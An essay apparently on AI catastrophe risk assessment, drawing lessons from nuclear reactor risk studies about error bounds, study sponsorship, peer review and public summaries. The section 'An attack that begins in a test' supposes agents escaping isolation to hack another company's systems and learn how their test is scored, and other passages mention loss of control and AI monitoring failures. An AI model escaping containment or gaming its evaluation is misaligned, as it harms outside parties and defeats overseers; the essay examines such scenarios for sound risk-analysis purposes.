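Suppose a study calculates a risk of one in a million. There is one chance in 1,000 that the analysis is flawed, and if it is, the risk is one in 100. The formula gives

0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or about 11 in a million. Roughly 10 of the 11 come from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. If the analysts refined their calculation until it gave one in a billion, the result would fall only from 11 to 10 in a million.

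An analysis that leaves out a step can be wrong even when all its arithmetic is right. The designers of the American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 as Castle Bravo treated one form of the lithium in it as inert. That lithium took part in the reaction, and the explosion was more than twice as powerful as they had expected.

The formula can also be applied to WASH-1400. Suppose that in 1978 someone had thought there was one chance in ten that the study was badly flawed, and had then fallen back on the limit set by experience, one meltdown in 100 reactor-years. The risk would have been

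0.00005 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001

or about one in 1,000, some 20 times the published estimate. Using the limit as if it were an estimate makes this figure too high for someone with those beliefs. Yet it is still lower than the rate that Minarick and Kukielka later calculated from near misses.

The formula is weak because somebody has to choose its last two numbers. Both are the kind of opinion about a total that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust, and a pessimist can make almost any study look worthless by choosing large numbers. The formula is more useful for testing a claim of extreme safety. Anyone who says that the risk of an AI catastrophe is one in a billion must also be almost certain that the study has left nothing important out. A high estimate needs much less correction. If the calculated risk is one in ten, a one-in-ten chance that the true figure is only one in 100 lowers the estimate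 to about 9 per cent.

### An attack that begins in a test

Suppose an AI developer is testing how well a group of agents can carry out cyberattacks. The agents are meant to be isolated, but they escape and break into another company's systems to learn how the test is scored. The damage might be small, but this case is a useful check on existing lists of AI accident scenarios.

SaferAI's nine cyberattack scenarios leave out an attack that no person directs, because each starts with a human attacker. Jackson and colleagues see the same limit in established cybersecurity methods, which assume that people direct the attacks. Wisakanto and colleagues' method might lead an assessor to identify such an attack, since it requires considering what tools and access a system has. But the assessor would have to think of applying the method to a test as well as to the finished product.

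People already expect something of this kind in general terms. Jackson and colleagues mention AI systems that evade safeguards and dangers that arise when several agents interact, and "loss of control" is a familiar heading. But these broad categories don't give the steps of an accident. Rasmussen's team knew that power plants could catch fire, but they could not infer from that how often a fire would start among the cables or which valves would then fail. Analysts have to describe the steps before they can estimate a frequency or look for missing safeguards.

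The fire at Browns Ferry also began during a check, in that case for air leaks. A list of accident scenarios based on how a system normally works is likely to leave out accidents during testing, repair and training, when people may switch off safeguards or push the system to its limits. AI safety institutes test for dangerous capabilities themselves, so a risk study by one of them should include accidents that its own tests could cause.

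The same case shows how a bound can fail. Agents with no connection to the outside world can't attack anyone there, so analysts don't need to list the ways they might try. If the isolation fails, every scenario it was supposed to rule out becomes possible.

### Estimates as lower bounds

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' 2026 workshop thought that current AI risk models give lower bounds on the risk. This is reasonable as far as coverage goes, since each model includes only some of the ways AI could cause harm, and including more of them can only raise the total.

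A published total can leave out scenarios and still be too high. A partial sum is a lower bound only if its entries are not too high, and SaferAI's models assume that attackers have full access to the AI and face no new defences, which could raise their estimates. Counting the same harm twice would also make the sum too high, and this is a real risk for anyone who works from a general catalogue. Jackson and colleagues note that the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large collection of possible and observed AI risks, contains many overlapping entries.

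If a total is a lower bound, a government can use it to show that a risk exceeds a limit, but not that the risk is below one. It also can't use the total to show that AI is safer than a hazard such as air travel, whose record includes accidents from every cause.

Comparisons between developers can also mislead, because each total covers only the scenarios that the developer lists. Suppose one company lists five scenarios with a combined risk of three in 100,000, and another lists the same five and seven more, with a combined risk of five in 100,000. The second company looks more dangerous, perhaps only because it searched harder. A public body that rewarded the lower total would give companies a reason to stop looking for scenarios. It could avoid this by comparing the companies only on the five scenarios they share, or by setting the list itself.

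## Who should carry out the study

A public body that sets the list of scenarios also has to choose an organisation to do the analysis. The AEC never fully separated these two roles for WASH-1400. It commissioned the study, paid for it and supplied some of the people who did it, and at the time its job included promoting nuclear power.

### The people and motives behind WASH-1400

In 1970, Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska, a critic of nuclear power, helped prompt the study by asking for the unpublished update of WASH-740. Bartel reports that the AEC refused to release it but promised a new study. Supporters of nuclear power had wanted for years to overturn WASH-740's alarming results. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, an article by the agency's historian, adds that some AEC officials hoped to prove reactors safe by comparing meltdowns with other disasters.

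The AEC also had to consider the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the nuclear industry has to pay after an accident. Congress would have to decide whether to extend it. In a policy statement that the NRC's chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), the commissioners called WASH-1400 an "in-house study" that the AEC had begun in order to prepare recommendations on the Act. A low estimate would have helped the AEC with the public, its critics and Congress's decision on the Act.

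Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had its own interest in a study, because environmentalists were challenging the committee's authority over nuclear power. In 1972 Saul Levine, an AEC official on temporary assignment to the committee, suggested that it take charge of the issue by requesting a study of both the consequences and the probabilities of reactor accidents. The AEC had decided on a new study a few months earlier, but the committee's interest led the agency to plan a much larger study than any before.

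The AEC wanted the study to have some independence, so it looked for a leader outside the agency and, after a slow search, found Norman Rasmussen at MIT. That independence was limited, because Rasmussen had worked for the AEC under contract before, and Levine, who directed the project day to day, was an AEC employee. The team of more than 50 included AEC staff and contractors, such as the specialists at Battelle's Columbus laboratories who modelled how radioactive material behaves inside a containment building.

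Levine had argued for WASH-1400 and run it, and he soon had to judge how far to rely on it. In 1975 he used it to review the NRC's regulations and found some too strict and others inadequate. By 1976 he headed the NRC's research office, which could largely choose its own projects, and he tried to use that freedom to fill the study's gaps. He knew the study's weaknesses and had a budget to work on them, but he also had a personal stake in deciding which criticisms deserved money.

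The draft put the probability of a meltdown far above what the AEC had assumed, so the AEC's motives did not determine the main result. Those motives are easier to see in the executive summary, which stated the low probabilities more confidently than the data justified. A German team under Adolf Birkhofer later studied the Biblis plant with similar techniques and got similar results. That makes it less likely that the AEC's choice of staff distorted the calculation, although two teams that use the same method can share its errors.

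### What a national laboratory supplies

The NRC relied heavily on Sandia National Laboratories for NUREG-1150 and SOARCA. A contractor runs Sandia for the Department of Energy, and Sandia develops MELCOR, the computer model of a reactor meltdown that SOARCA used. A regulator would struggle to assemble such an organisation for a single study. The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 bill, says more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers work at the department's 17 national laboratories. Many hold security clearances, and the laboratories have computers for classified and unclassified work.

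Sandia's other advantage was continuity. When a team breaks up after each study, the next team has to relearn why the last one made particular assumptions. After the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the WASH-1400 summary in 1979, Sandia began research on two of the study's weak points, fires and human error. In 1990, NUREG-1150 counted fires among the main threats to the core at Peach Bottom. SOARCA began studying the same plant again in 2007.

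A laboratory isn't financially independent of its sponsor. The NRC chose the questions, paid for the work and had its own staff work on both studies. Sandia's managers would have known that future contracts depended on the NRC. The Department of Energy, which owned the laboratory, also had an interest because it had inherited the AEC's job of developing nuclear power. SOARCA's findings were reassuring, and an outsider can't tell from the findings alone whether the NRC's wishes influenced them.

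A laboratory's reputation also doesn't guarantee a reliable number. Brookhaven and Sandia are both national laboratories, but they gave widely different estimates of how often operators would fail at the same emergency task.

### An institute or a national laboratory

An AI safety institute could carry out an AI risk study itself. Its staff know better than most outsiders what the results of its tests mean. But developers can usually end the agreements that give it access, so it has a reason to avoid offending them. The British and American institutes also belong to departments that want their countries' AI industries to grow, which gives them a milder form of the AEC's conflict of interest.

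The work also requires more than skill in testing. Jackson and colleagues report that a risk modelling team needs specialists in the harm itself, such as biologists, as well as people who understand how AI changes the way an attack unfolds. A single organisation doesn't always have both.

Two American bills would have placed the work in the Department of Energy, which owns the national laboratories. The 2024 bill would have funded AI development and required risk evaluation in the same programme, at $2.4 billion a year. That would have repeated the AEC's mistake of making one agency responsible for both promotion and safety. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists the bill as defunct in its entry *Department of Energy AI Act*.

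The second bill is closer to a commission for a risk study. U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September of that year. It would create a testing programme to collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents" for each advanced system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. On request, developers would have to hand over their code, training data and model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who refused would be fined at least $1 million a day and could not release the system.

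No voluntary agreement gives an institute that much access. However, the bill defines an incident so broadly that the frequency of incidents could be a poor measure of catastrophe risk. An AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions counts as a loss of control, and so does one that permanently escapes its operators. If a test produced 1,000 incidents of the first kind and none of the second, the programme would report a high likelihood of incidents, but its analysts would still know little about catastrophe. They would need to sort incidents by severity, as Kaplan and Garrick did with their table of scenarios.

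The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, so it also might not build up long experience as Sandia did. The bill provides for independent outside assessments only "to the extent feasible".

Congress has made little progress on the bill. LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, showed no action by June 2026 beyond referral to a committee on the day the senators introduced it. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders in mid-September for a vote on their AI bill. A Senate hearing on AI agents at the end of that month closed without agreement on next steps, according to Krishnan (2026) in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*.

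### RAND and the European contracts

A federally funded research and development centre is an organisation outside the civil service that works for a government department under a long-term contract. RAND, a research institute, runs one for the Department of Homeland Security. In 2022 the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act required the department to coordinate an assessment of threats to civilisation, including AI, nuclear war and asteroids, with estimates of likelihood where these were feasible and credible. The department gave the work to RAND's centre.

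In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) estimated some likelihoods, such as one supervolcanic eruption in about 15,000 years. (This is Anu Narayanan, not Kapoor's co-author.) But in their summary, they called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and gave no figure. They had found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling, and they expected even structured expert elicitation to fall short for such a new risk.

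Willis and colleagues had a second reason for not centring the assessment on probabilities. People often use probabilities to compare risks, but the six threats arise in very different ways and the evidence for them differs just as much. They thought comparing the threats by probability would hide more than it revealed. Instead, they asked the same questions about each threat: how it could cause harm, what the consequences would be, what people could do about it and how good the evidence was. This let them show which parts of each chain of events people understood.

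RAND's centre was therefore able to tell its sponsor that it could not justify a numerical estimate, which counts in favour of the arrangement. But the assessment is weak evidence of what such a centre could achieve with more resources. The team reviewed unclassified literature rather than testing models, and listed two people for the work on AI. It also finished before SaferAI's group published its cyberattack models.

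RAND has since returned to the subject. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) consulted 24 American experts for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* to identify the most promising ways to make an AI catastrophe less likely. Their study is closer to a ranking of safeguards than to an overall estimate. It also shows the advantage of a standing institution, which can return to a question after its first report.

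The EU's AI Office has instead contracted out risk modelling, with separate lots for different kinds of risk. A consortium can bring together biologists, security specialists and forecasters, a mix of expertise that no single institute has. The sponsor can also replace a weak contractor or give two teams the same question. But the team may break up when the contract ends. Few organisations are qualified, and some of them also work for AI companies.

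If a sponsor hires several teams, somebody has to combine their results. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop considered copying the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses models that separate groups have built. But they saw a danger in its reliance on consensus, which lets governments that prefer low estimates put pressure on it. AI companies and the countries that host them would have similar reasons to press for low estimates.

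### Developers with an outside checker

The developer could also do the first analysis itself. Some workshop participants wanted developers to produce at least the baseline risk models, and outsiders to check, challenge or extend them using their own information. A developer knows how its safeguards work and can see how customers use its models. But it also has the strongest commercial reason to underestimate the risk, so the arrangement depends on how well outsiders check its analysis.

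In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would too. These evaluators could see things that a test of the finished product would miss. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that works with AI companies to study their models, gave senators an example at the hearing that Krishnan reported. AI agents do so much so quickly that people often can't supervise them in detail, so companies use other AI systems to monitor them. An evaluator inside the company could examine how often that monitoring fails.

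A pledge is weak because the company can withdraw it. An evaluator who expects to lose access after a harsh report has much the same incentive as an employee to avoid writing one. These evaluators' independence will depend on who pays them, who can remove them and whether they can report to a government without the company's permission.

Senate negotiators have discussed a compulsory version. Under the proposal, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. The proposal had little chance of becoming law because President Trump had said existing powers were adequate.

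### Weighing independence against access

Jackson and colleagues' workshop produced a rule that an organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit it. Read strictly, the rule would bar an AI safety institute that helped a company repair its safeguards from then estimating the remaining risk, because the institute would be assessing its own work. The same would apply to embedded evaluators who advised the company. Jackson and colleagues suggest research into assigning evaluators at random, which would stop a company from choosing a lenient one.

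The rule is sensible but has a cost, because organisations often learn how AI companies work by working for them. An invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose the true risk of some accident is one in 1,000 a year. The developer's analysts know the system well enough to be within a factor of three, but their employer's interests pull every estimate down fivefold. Their figure will lie between

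1/1,000 × 1/5 × 1/3 = 1/15,000

and

1/1,000 × 1/5 × 3 ≈ 1/1,700

so it is always too low. An outside team has no such bias but knows the system only to within a factor of 30. Its figure could be anywhere from one in 30,000 to one in 33. The outsiders are more honest, but an official would learn less from them. If a checker could discover that the insiders were five times too low, multiplying their figure by five would bring it within a factor of three of the truth. Nobody can correct the outsiders' figure in the same way, because their errors have no fixed direction.

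This favours using the developer's knowledge, provided that someone else can measure the bias. It doesn't favour leaving the whole study to the developer, because other organisations and experts hold much of the necessary information. In the case of a biological attack, for example, the company knows how often people get past its safeguards, but intelligence agencies know more about who is trying to build biological weapons, and biologists know more about the laboratory work. A company can't easily obtain classified intelligence, and a national laboratory can't see a company's records without permission or legal authority.

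A study of catastrophe should therefore probably be divided among several organisations. Developers would supply data and a first model of their own safeguards. A national laboratory or federally funded centre, with security-cleared staff and a multi-year contract, would build the full AI risk model. The institute could contribute its test results and help the analysts interpret them, but should not have the final word on safeguards it had helped design. The agency that paid for the study should have no duty to promote AI.

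Companies may still hold back records that could lead to a penalty. Workshop participants pointed to a solution from aviation, where NASA runs a reporting system because airlines hesitated to give safety data directly to their regulator. An AI study could use a similar intermediary to collect incident reports and pass on what the analysts need. Participants also wanted legal protection for companies that disclose a danger in good faith before fixing it.

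### How to compare the arrangements

The reactor studies can't show which arrangement is best, because studies by different organizations usually used different methods too. Science Applications, for example, produced two very different estimates of meltdown risk, but both the client and the method had changed, so nobody can tell how much the client mattered.

A government could test how much the choice of who carries out an AI risk study affects the result by giving two bodies with different sponsors the same scenario, evidence and method. If a developer's team and a national laboratory reached similar results, the choice between them would matter less than people fear. If the developer's risk estimate was much lower, the government could compare the two models step by step to find where they differed.

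A second experiment would measure the value of access to a company's internal records. One team would estimate a risk from public information, record its answer, and then repeat the work with the records. If the estimate hardly moved and its error band stayed just as wide, a government would have little reason to give up independence in return for access.

Predictions of frequent events could reveal a bias. Suppose a body makes 20 forecasts, such as the number of successful ransomware attacks on small firms in each of 20 countries. If each forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low, and the errors are independent, 15 or more will be too low only about 2 per cent of the time. Such a result would suggest a bias towards low figures. The errors won't be fully independent, because one mistaken assumption could affect all 20 countries, so a sponsor should look at forecasts from several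 years and several kinds of harm before concluding that the body is biased.

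## What peer review can and cannot secure

Outside reviewers can correct some of the errors in a risk study, whoever carries it out. But Lewis and colleagues wrote that review by qualified people cannot assure that a study is right, only that it meets "the normal quality standards current in the trade". They still thought that a report of WASH-1400's size could earn confidence only through a systematic and deep review, which in their view it had not had.

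### The comments on WASH-1400

In 1974 the AEC circulated a draft of WASH-1400, which drew more than 1,800 pages of comments. The NRC announced the final version on 30 October 1975. In its press release, which Hendrie quoted to Congress in 1979, the NRC claimed that the team had carefully considered all the comments.

Few people could comment well. Checking so large a study took money and staff, and many of the country's experts on reactor risk worked for the reactor industry and might hesitate to criticise it. The Environmental Protection Agency, the American Physical Society and the Union of Concerned Scientists were among those that tried to review the study. Many reviews came out after the final version, too late to improve it.

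The comments were also very uneven. Lewis's panel complained that, in the argument over reactors, a peer comment had come to mean "anything written by anybody to anybody asserting anything about anything". The study had encouraged this by suggesting, in its summary and two of its chapters, that the risk was acceptable, so people argued about that and spent less effort on the calculations.

Rasmussen's team sorted similar comments into groups and wrote a general answer to each group. The panel did not object to the grouping, but found that the team had ignored or evaded some sound criticisms. One company's reviewer had counted 45 deficiencies in the draft and told the panel that 34 remained in the final version.

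The panel checked one reply itself. Some commenters had worried that a reactor accident could contaminate groundwater. The team answered that if the groundwater ran into a fairly small river, one carrying 13,000 cubic feet of water a second, the radioactive strontium in it would stay well below the permitted level. But WASH-1400's own figures had more than 100 curies of strontium (a curie is a unit of radioactivity) entering the river every day for a year. The river carries about 32 billion litres a day, so the concentration would be at least

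100 curies / 32 billion litres ≈ 3 billionths of a curie per litre

The limit for drinking water was then 0.3 billionths, so the river would have exceeded it tenfold.

The team had also defended fault trees with a chart of 50 cases in which the predicted failure rate was within a factor of four of the observed rate. The team did not mention that these were simple devices such as meters and switches, whose failure rate depends on one component with a known record. The chart therefore gave little evidence about whether fault trees work for a whole reactor.

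The panel could catch the groundwater error because WASH-1400 gave the necessary numbers. Elsewhere, readers often couldn't follow the calculations. The study was nearly a foot thick, with 11 appendices, no continuous page numbers and no index. Thirty pages on common-cause failures appeared twice, word for word, and another appendix cited both places without noting the repetition. Every panel member had tried to find out how the study treated some subject and had gone from appendix to appendix without quite reaching the answer. The panel concluded that outsiders had no good way to assure themselves that the results were right, though it did not conclude that the results were wrong.

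In January 1979 the NRC accepted that the review had been inadequate and told its staff to re-examine how the agency reviewed risk studies.

### The seven reviewers

Morris Udall, a House committee chairman who had held hearings on WASH-1400, asked the NRC in March 1977 to convene the panel. He asked that it report directly to the commissioners and include critics from outside the agency. The NRC set it up that July and asked it to clarify the study's achievements and limitations, assess the comments and the replies to them, examine the current state of the method, and advise whether and how regulators should use the method.

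Saul Levine, who had managed WASH-1400 day to day, approached Lewis about chairing the group. The two then redrafted its charter and proposed its members, so the study's manager helped choose its reviewers. The reviewers included people who had criticised the study, praised it or taken no position.

| Member | Position in 1977 | Earlier connection with the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Harold Lewis (chair) | Physicist, University of California, Santa Barbara | Led the American Physical Society's 1975 study of reactor safety |
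| Robert Budnitz | Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory | Worked on the same 1975 study |
| Herbert Kouts | Brookhaven National Laboratory | Directed reactor safety research at the AEC, then research at the NRC |
| Walter Loewenstein | EPRI | Ran EPRI's safety and analysis department |
| William Rowe | Environmental Protection Agency | His agency had commented on WASH-1400 |
| Frank von Hippel | Physicist, Princeton University | Worked on the 1975 study; a well-known critic of WASH-1400 |
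| Fredrik Zachariasen | Physicist, California Institute of Technology | None listed |

In May 1978 Lewis wrote to the NRC's chairman about Budnitz, who had accepted a job as Levine's deputy. Lewis wanted to keep him in the group because he trusted him and needed him for balance. He pointed out that a suspicious person could also object to several other members, including Lewis himself, and he rejected the idea that "only those who have no prior experience in a subject are credible". That was a reasonable answer in a field with so few experts. Budnitz started the job in August, a month before the group delivered a report that severely criticized Levine's study.

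Members could also disagree in print. Von Hippel recorded his doubts about the method in a footnote and dissociated himself from the entire section on an accusation by the Union of Concerned Scientists. E. Gilbert, a member of Rasmussen's team, had written memos on whether the study should collect only evidence that quality control at nuclear plants was adequate or consider the faults that inspectors had actually found. Gilbert recommended the second approach. The panel found that the team had rejected the first, but strongly disapproved of the team for seriously considering it. Nobody could have learned of this choice from the published study, so the panel had to read the memos and question Gilbert.

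The group's opinions were more balanced than its expertise. None of its seven members had a professional background in human factors, the study of how people operate equipment and make mistakes, although WASH-1400's results depended heavily on its estimates of human error rates. The group also received few outside comments on those estimates. Several specialists it consulted thought they were well done given the poor data, but the group acknowledged that nobody had reviewed them substantively.

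The panel thought WASH-1400 had probably underrated how much operators would help during an accident. Six months later, operators at Three Mile Island made an accident worse. One accident doesn't refute the panel, which had also warned that the study might have overlooked serious human errors. But nobody had properly reviewed how operators affect an accident, and their actions turned out to matter a great deal.

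The group heard testimony for a year from NRC staff, the industry and critics. Its 12 meetings took up 26 days, which for seven people comes to

7 × 26 = 182 working days

or less than one person's working year. Even allowing for what the members did between meetings, they could check only a small part of a study on which more than 50 people had worked.

### A draft that the NRC did again

The NRC published a first draft of NUREG-1150 in February 1987. Three American groups formally reviewed it, and all three found defects in the method. The most thorough review came from a panel led by William Kastenberg of the University of California, Los Angeles. The NRC's research office then redid the study with new analysis and better data, and released a second draft in 1989. These reviews had far more effect than the comments on WASH-1400 because they came while the analysts still had the time and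 money to start again.

A committee of the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, reviewed both drafts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also wanted a new committee to review the second draft, because it planned to use the results in its policy on severe accidents. Herbert Kouts, who had sat on Lewis's panel, chaired the new committee, which worked under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the law on outside advisers to government agencies. Its nine unpaid members came from four countries and questioned NRC staff and contractors at public meetings.

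The commissioners asked the committee five questions. The first was whether the new draft adequately reflected the Kastenberg panel's comments. The others were about the treatment of uncertainty, the cutoff for rare accidents, whether the methods could become standard, and what still needed improvement.

In the report that Taylor sent to the commissioners in August 1990, the committee gave a qualified yes to the first question. It said the staff had dealt with the comments as far as time, money and knowledge allowed, and that the remaining gaps came largely from a lack of knowledge. The committee called NUREG-1150 a good report and a step forward from WASH-1400, but considered the treatment of human error and the use of expert opinion its weakest parts. It also criticised the event trees that modelled what happens after core damage. These had about 100 branching points for each plant, and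 the committee thought that so much detail implied more insight into the physics than anyone had.

The committee admitted that it could not repeat the analyses or assess whether the results were complete or correct. It still had trouble following some calculations. For instance, the analysts assumed that Surry could survive another three hours without instruments or controls after a power cut had drained its batteries, and they did not explain why. The committee's approval is therefore good evidence about the method but much weaker evidence about the numbers.

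The NRC handled criticism more openly this time. In *Final Version of NUREG-1150, Volume 3*, Taylor (1991) sent the commissioners the reviewers' comments, each followed by the staff's reply. The staff accepted that the study had left out accidents during shutdown and said it had begun to examine them at two plants. It defended leaving out breaks in the main steam lines because a rough, cautious calculation had shown that they added little at the plants concerned. It declined to include sabotage because the threat could change too much over time. Readers may disagree with any of these answers, but they can see each objection and the staff's reasoning.

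### Did the reviewers judge their own work?

The Kouts committee was less independent than its formal procedure suggests. Rasmussen sat on it and helped to compare NUREG-1150 with his own study. Kastenberg helped to judge whether the NRC had addressed his own panel's criticisms. Kouts had once directed the research office that both produced NUREG-1150 and organised the committee. Leo LeSage served on the committee while chairing the American Nuclear Society's review, whose members at one time included an employee of Virginia Power, the owner of Surry.

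Kastenberg's membership is the easiest to defend. He knew what his panel had meant and had no obvious reason to excuse the NRC for ignoring it. Rasmussen had more reason to protect his earlier work, but he signed a report that showed how far WASH-1400 had overestimated some radioactive releases.

The larger problem is that reviewers with similar backgrounds can miss the same error, just as one cause can disable several safeguards. If their shared training made them miss it, further reviews by similar people won't find it either. The members of Kouts's committee came from regulators, laboratories, universities and industry, and most had worked on reactor safety for years. They were well placed to find mistakes in how the analysts had applied PRA, but less likely to ask, as von Hippel had, whether PRA could support such low probabilities.

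### Outside review of AI risk reports

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has had the broadest review of this kind in AI. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About 100 experts contributed to the first edition, and a panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD gave advice. AI companies and civil society groups also commented on drafts, but the writers had the final say. Because the report surveys research and does not calculate a risk, its reviewers could check whether it represented the evidence fairly but had no overall estimate whose calculation they could trace.

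Some companies have had particular risk assessments reviewed by outsiders they chose. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and retrain. Before the release, it asked outside experts, including METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio, to review its tests of whether someone could retrain the models for biological or cyber attacks. OpenAI then published which recommendations it had and had not adopted, much as the NRC did in 1991. In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the work of its users or developers. METR reviewed the report and published its own assessment, agreeing that the risk was very low but disputing some of the reasoning.

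The British and American AI safety institutes compared their work by jointly testing an Anthropic model in November 2024 and an OpenAI model the following month. Each could notice the other's mistakes, but both had produced the results and so had more reason to defend them than a separate reviewer would have had.

Reviewers of AI risk studies also have few standards to judge them by. The European Union's code of practice calls for developers to use "state of the art" methods of risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it doesn't define these and that experts don't agree on what they are. If passing peer review shows only that a study meets its field's standards, it shows little when the field hasn't settled them. Reviewers can still find arithmetic errors, missing evidence and conclusions that don't follow.

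### Calculations that are dangerous to publish

To justify a low probability for one step of a biological attack, analysts might have to explain what usually goes wrong at that step and how an AI model could fix it. Publishing that explanation may help an attacker and so raise the risk they are trying to measure, but outsiders can't check the estimate without it.

Jackson and colleagues call for "transparent and tiered disclosure" alongside independent evaluation. Under tiered disclosure, different readers see different amounts of detail. For example, analysts might divide an attack into steps A, B and C and estimate the chance of success at each, assuming that the earlier steps worked:

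0.3 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.003

The public version could include these numbers but leave out what the steps are. Anyone could then check the multiplication and see that the result would be ten times higher if step C had a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.05. Reviewers with security clearance would see the evidence for the 0.05 and judge whether that figure was too low.

The public would have to trust both those reviewers and whoever decided what was too dangerous to print. WASH-1400 gives a reason for caution, because its team left a long section on quality control out of the final report. Gilbert later defended the decision, saying he thought the section reflected well on the government's inspectors but could have been misused by opponents of nuclear power. He may have been sincere, but a study's authors can easily mistake embarrassing information for information that is too dangerous to publish.

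Someone other than the authors should decide what the public version omits. The reviewers who see the full version could also publish a short statement on whether the omitted evidence supports the estimate and how far they disagree with it. The statement would reveal nothing useful to an attacker, and it would let readers know whether the reviewers had checked the estimate or only received it.

### What reviewers need

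Reviewers of an AI risk study need, at a minimum, calculations they can reproduce. For a computer model, that means the code, the inputs and the reason for each input, so that they can change an assumption and run the model again. Lewis's panel wanted study teams to keep their supporting documents and make them available to responsible reviewers, and it accepted that this would take money and staff time.

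Reviewers' time also needs funding, because unpaid reviewers will check only a sample of the work. Suppose a study contains 1,000 calculations, of which 20 are seriously wrong. A reviewer who checks 50 at random has about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one of the errors, but will find only one of the 20 on average. A sponsor could pay a second team to rebuild the parts that affect the total most. It should also pay for specialists in every important subject, so that none goes unexamined in the way human factors did in 1978. Checking a study's calculations won't reveal those the analysts never made, so some reviewers should list their own scenarios before they read the study's.

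Replies should be published next to the criticisms, as they were for NUREG-1150. If the study team groups and summarises the comments in its own words, the summary can omit the hardest ones.

Reviewers also need some power to delay release. Kouts's committee could only advise. The commissioners approved publication in December 1990, on condition that the staff made certain clarifications and answered the commission's standing safety advisers. Advice alone works if the sponsor wants to hear criticism. A government that has promised the public good news about AI may not, and its reviewers would then be in the position of those who commented on WASH-1400. An unlimited veto would be dangerous, because a reviewer with ties to an AI company could use it to suppress a high estimate. A fixed delay would avoid both problems. Reviewers could hold a study back for, say, three months while its authors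 answered serious objections. The sponsor could then publish it with any unresolved objections attached.

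## What the public is told: summaries and withheld results

Few people read a risk study or its reviews in full. Most know only the sponsor's summary or press release, and they learn nothing about results the sponsor withholds. Two decisions about what to tell the public damaged its trust. The AEC withheld a bad result in the mid-1960s, and in 1975 the NRC published a summary that was more reassuring than the study it came from.

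### The unpublished update of WASH-740

In 1964, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked the AEC whether it was time to revise WASH-740, whose worst case was 3,400 deaths. According to Bartel, Frank Pittman, the AEC's head of reactor research, warned that there was too little new research to improve the result, and that applying the same methods to larger reactors might give a worse one. A committee member thought that newer containment buildings and safety systems would make the result favourable, and the AEC went ahead with the revision.

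Pittman was right. The new estimates were worse because, as Wellock explains, bigger reactors contain more radioactive material. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, gives the worst case as up to 45,000 deaths. The AEC's two attempts to calculate a probability had failed, so it had nothing reassuring to publish alongside that figure. It told the Joint Committee that the consequences had grown but did not publish the update. Bartel attributes this to the update's flaws and its likely effect on public relations.

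It was reasonable to worry about the flaws, because a worst case without a probability doesn't tell people how concerned to be. But the AEC could have published the update and said that it didn't know the probability. It could also have included the limit its contractor had drawn from the operating record, one major accident in 500 years.

The update's existence was never secret, and opponents of nuclear power asked for it. The AEC refused them and, in 1970, Senator Gravel, but it had to promise him "an entirely new revision" of WASH-740. It first planned a small project with a few staff and about $200,000, which grew into WASH-1400 at about $4 million. According to WISE International, the AEC released the update in 1973 after a freedom-of-information request. If so, withholding the update only delayed its publication and gave critics evidence that the AEC hid bad results.

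### Lightning, meteors and poker hands

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an engineering dean at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that the way to win over the public was to compare the risks and benefits of all technologies. When the AEC first planned its new study in 1971, it wanted probabilities so that it could compare reactors with other hazards.

Dixy Lee Ray, the AEC's chairman, presented the first estimates to Congress in 1974. She compared the chance of a major accident with that of drawing four of a kind at poker, twice. A player dealt five cards gets four of a kind once in 4,165 hands on average, so the chance of doing it twice running is

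(1/4,165)² ≈ 1/17,000,000

Anyone can calculate how much exchanging cards improves a poker player's odds, because everyone knows what is in the pack, but nobody had a complete list of the ways a reactor could fail. Bartel reports that critics objected to the comparison with poker on similar grounds, because poker odds are far more certain than the probabilities in WASH-1400.

The executive summary that the NRC published in October 1975 made the comparison in a table. Four of its rows follow, with the basis of each figure added.

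| Cause of death | Deaths in 1969 | Chance per person per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 55,791 | 1 in 4,000 | Count |
| Air travel | 1,778 | 1 in 100,000 | Count |
| Lightning | 160 | 1 in 2,000,000 | Count |
| Reactor accidents (100 plants) | None given | 1 in 5,000,000,000 | Calculation |

The table makes lightning look 2,500 times as dangerous as reactors. But the lightning figure comes from a count of deaths, while the reactor figure depends on a long chain of estimates. Notes under the summary's charts put the uncertainty in the reactor estimates at a factor of five for probability and four for consequences, but the table had no error band. If both estimates were too low by those factors, the reactor risk would be 20 times higher, or one in 250 million, and lightning would be only 125 times as dangerous. Lewis's panel later found that the study's error bands were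 generally too narrow. If the true factors were 50 and 20, for example, the reactor risk could be as high as one in five million, and lightning would be only 2.5 times as dangerous.

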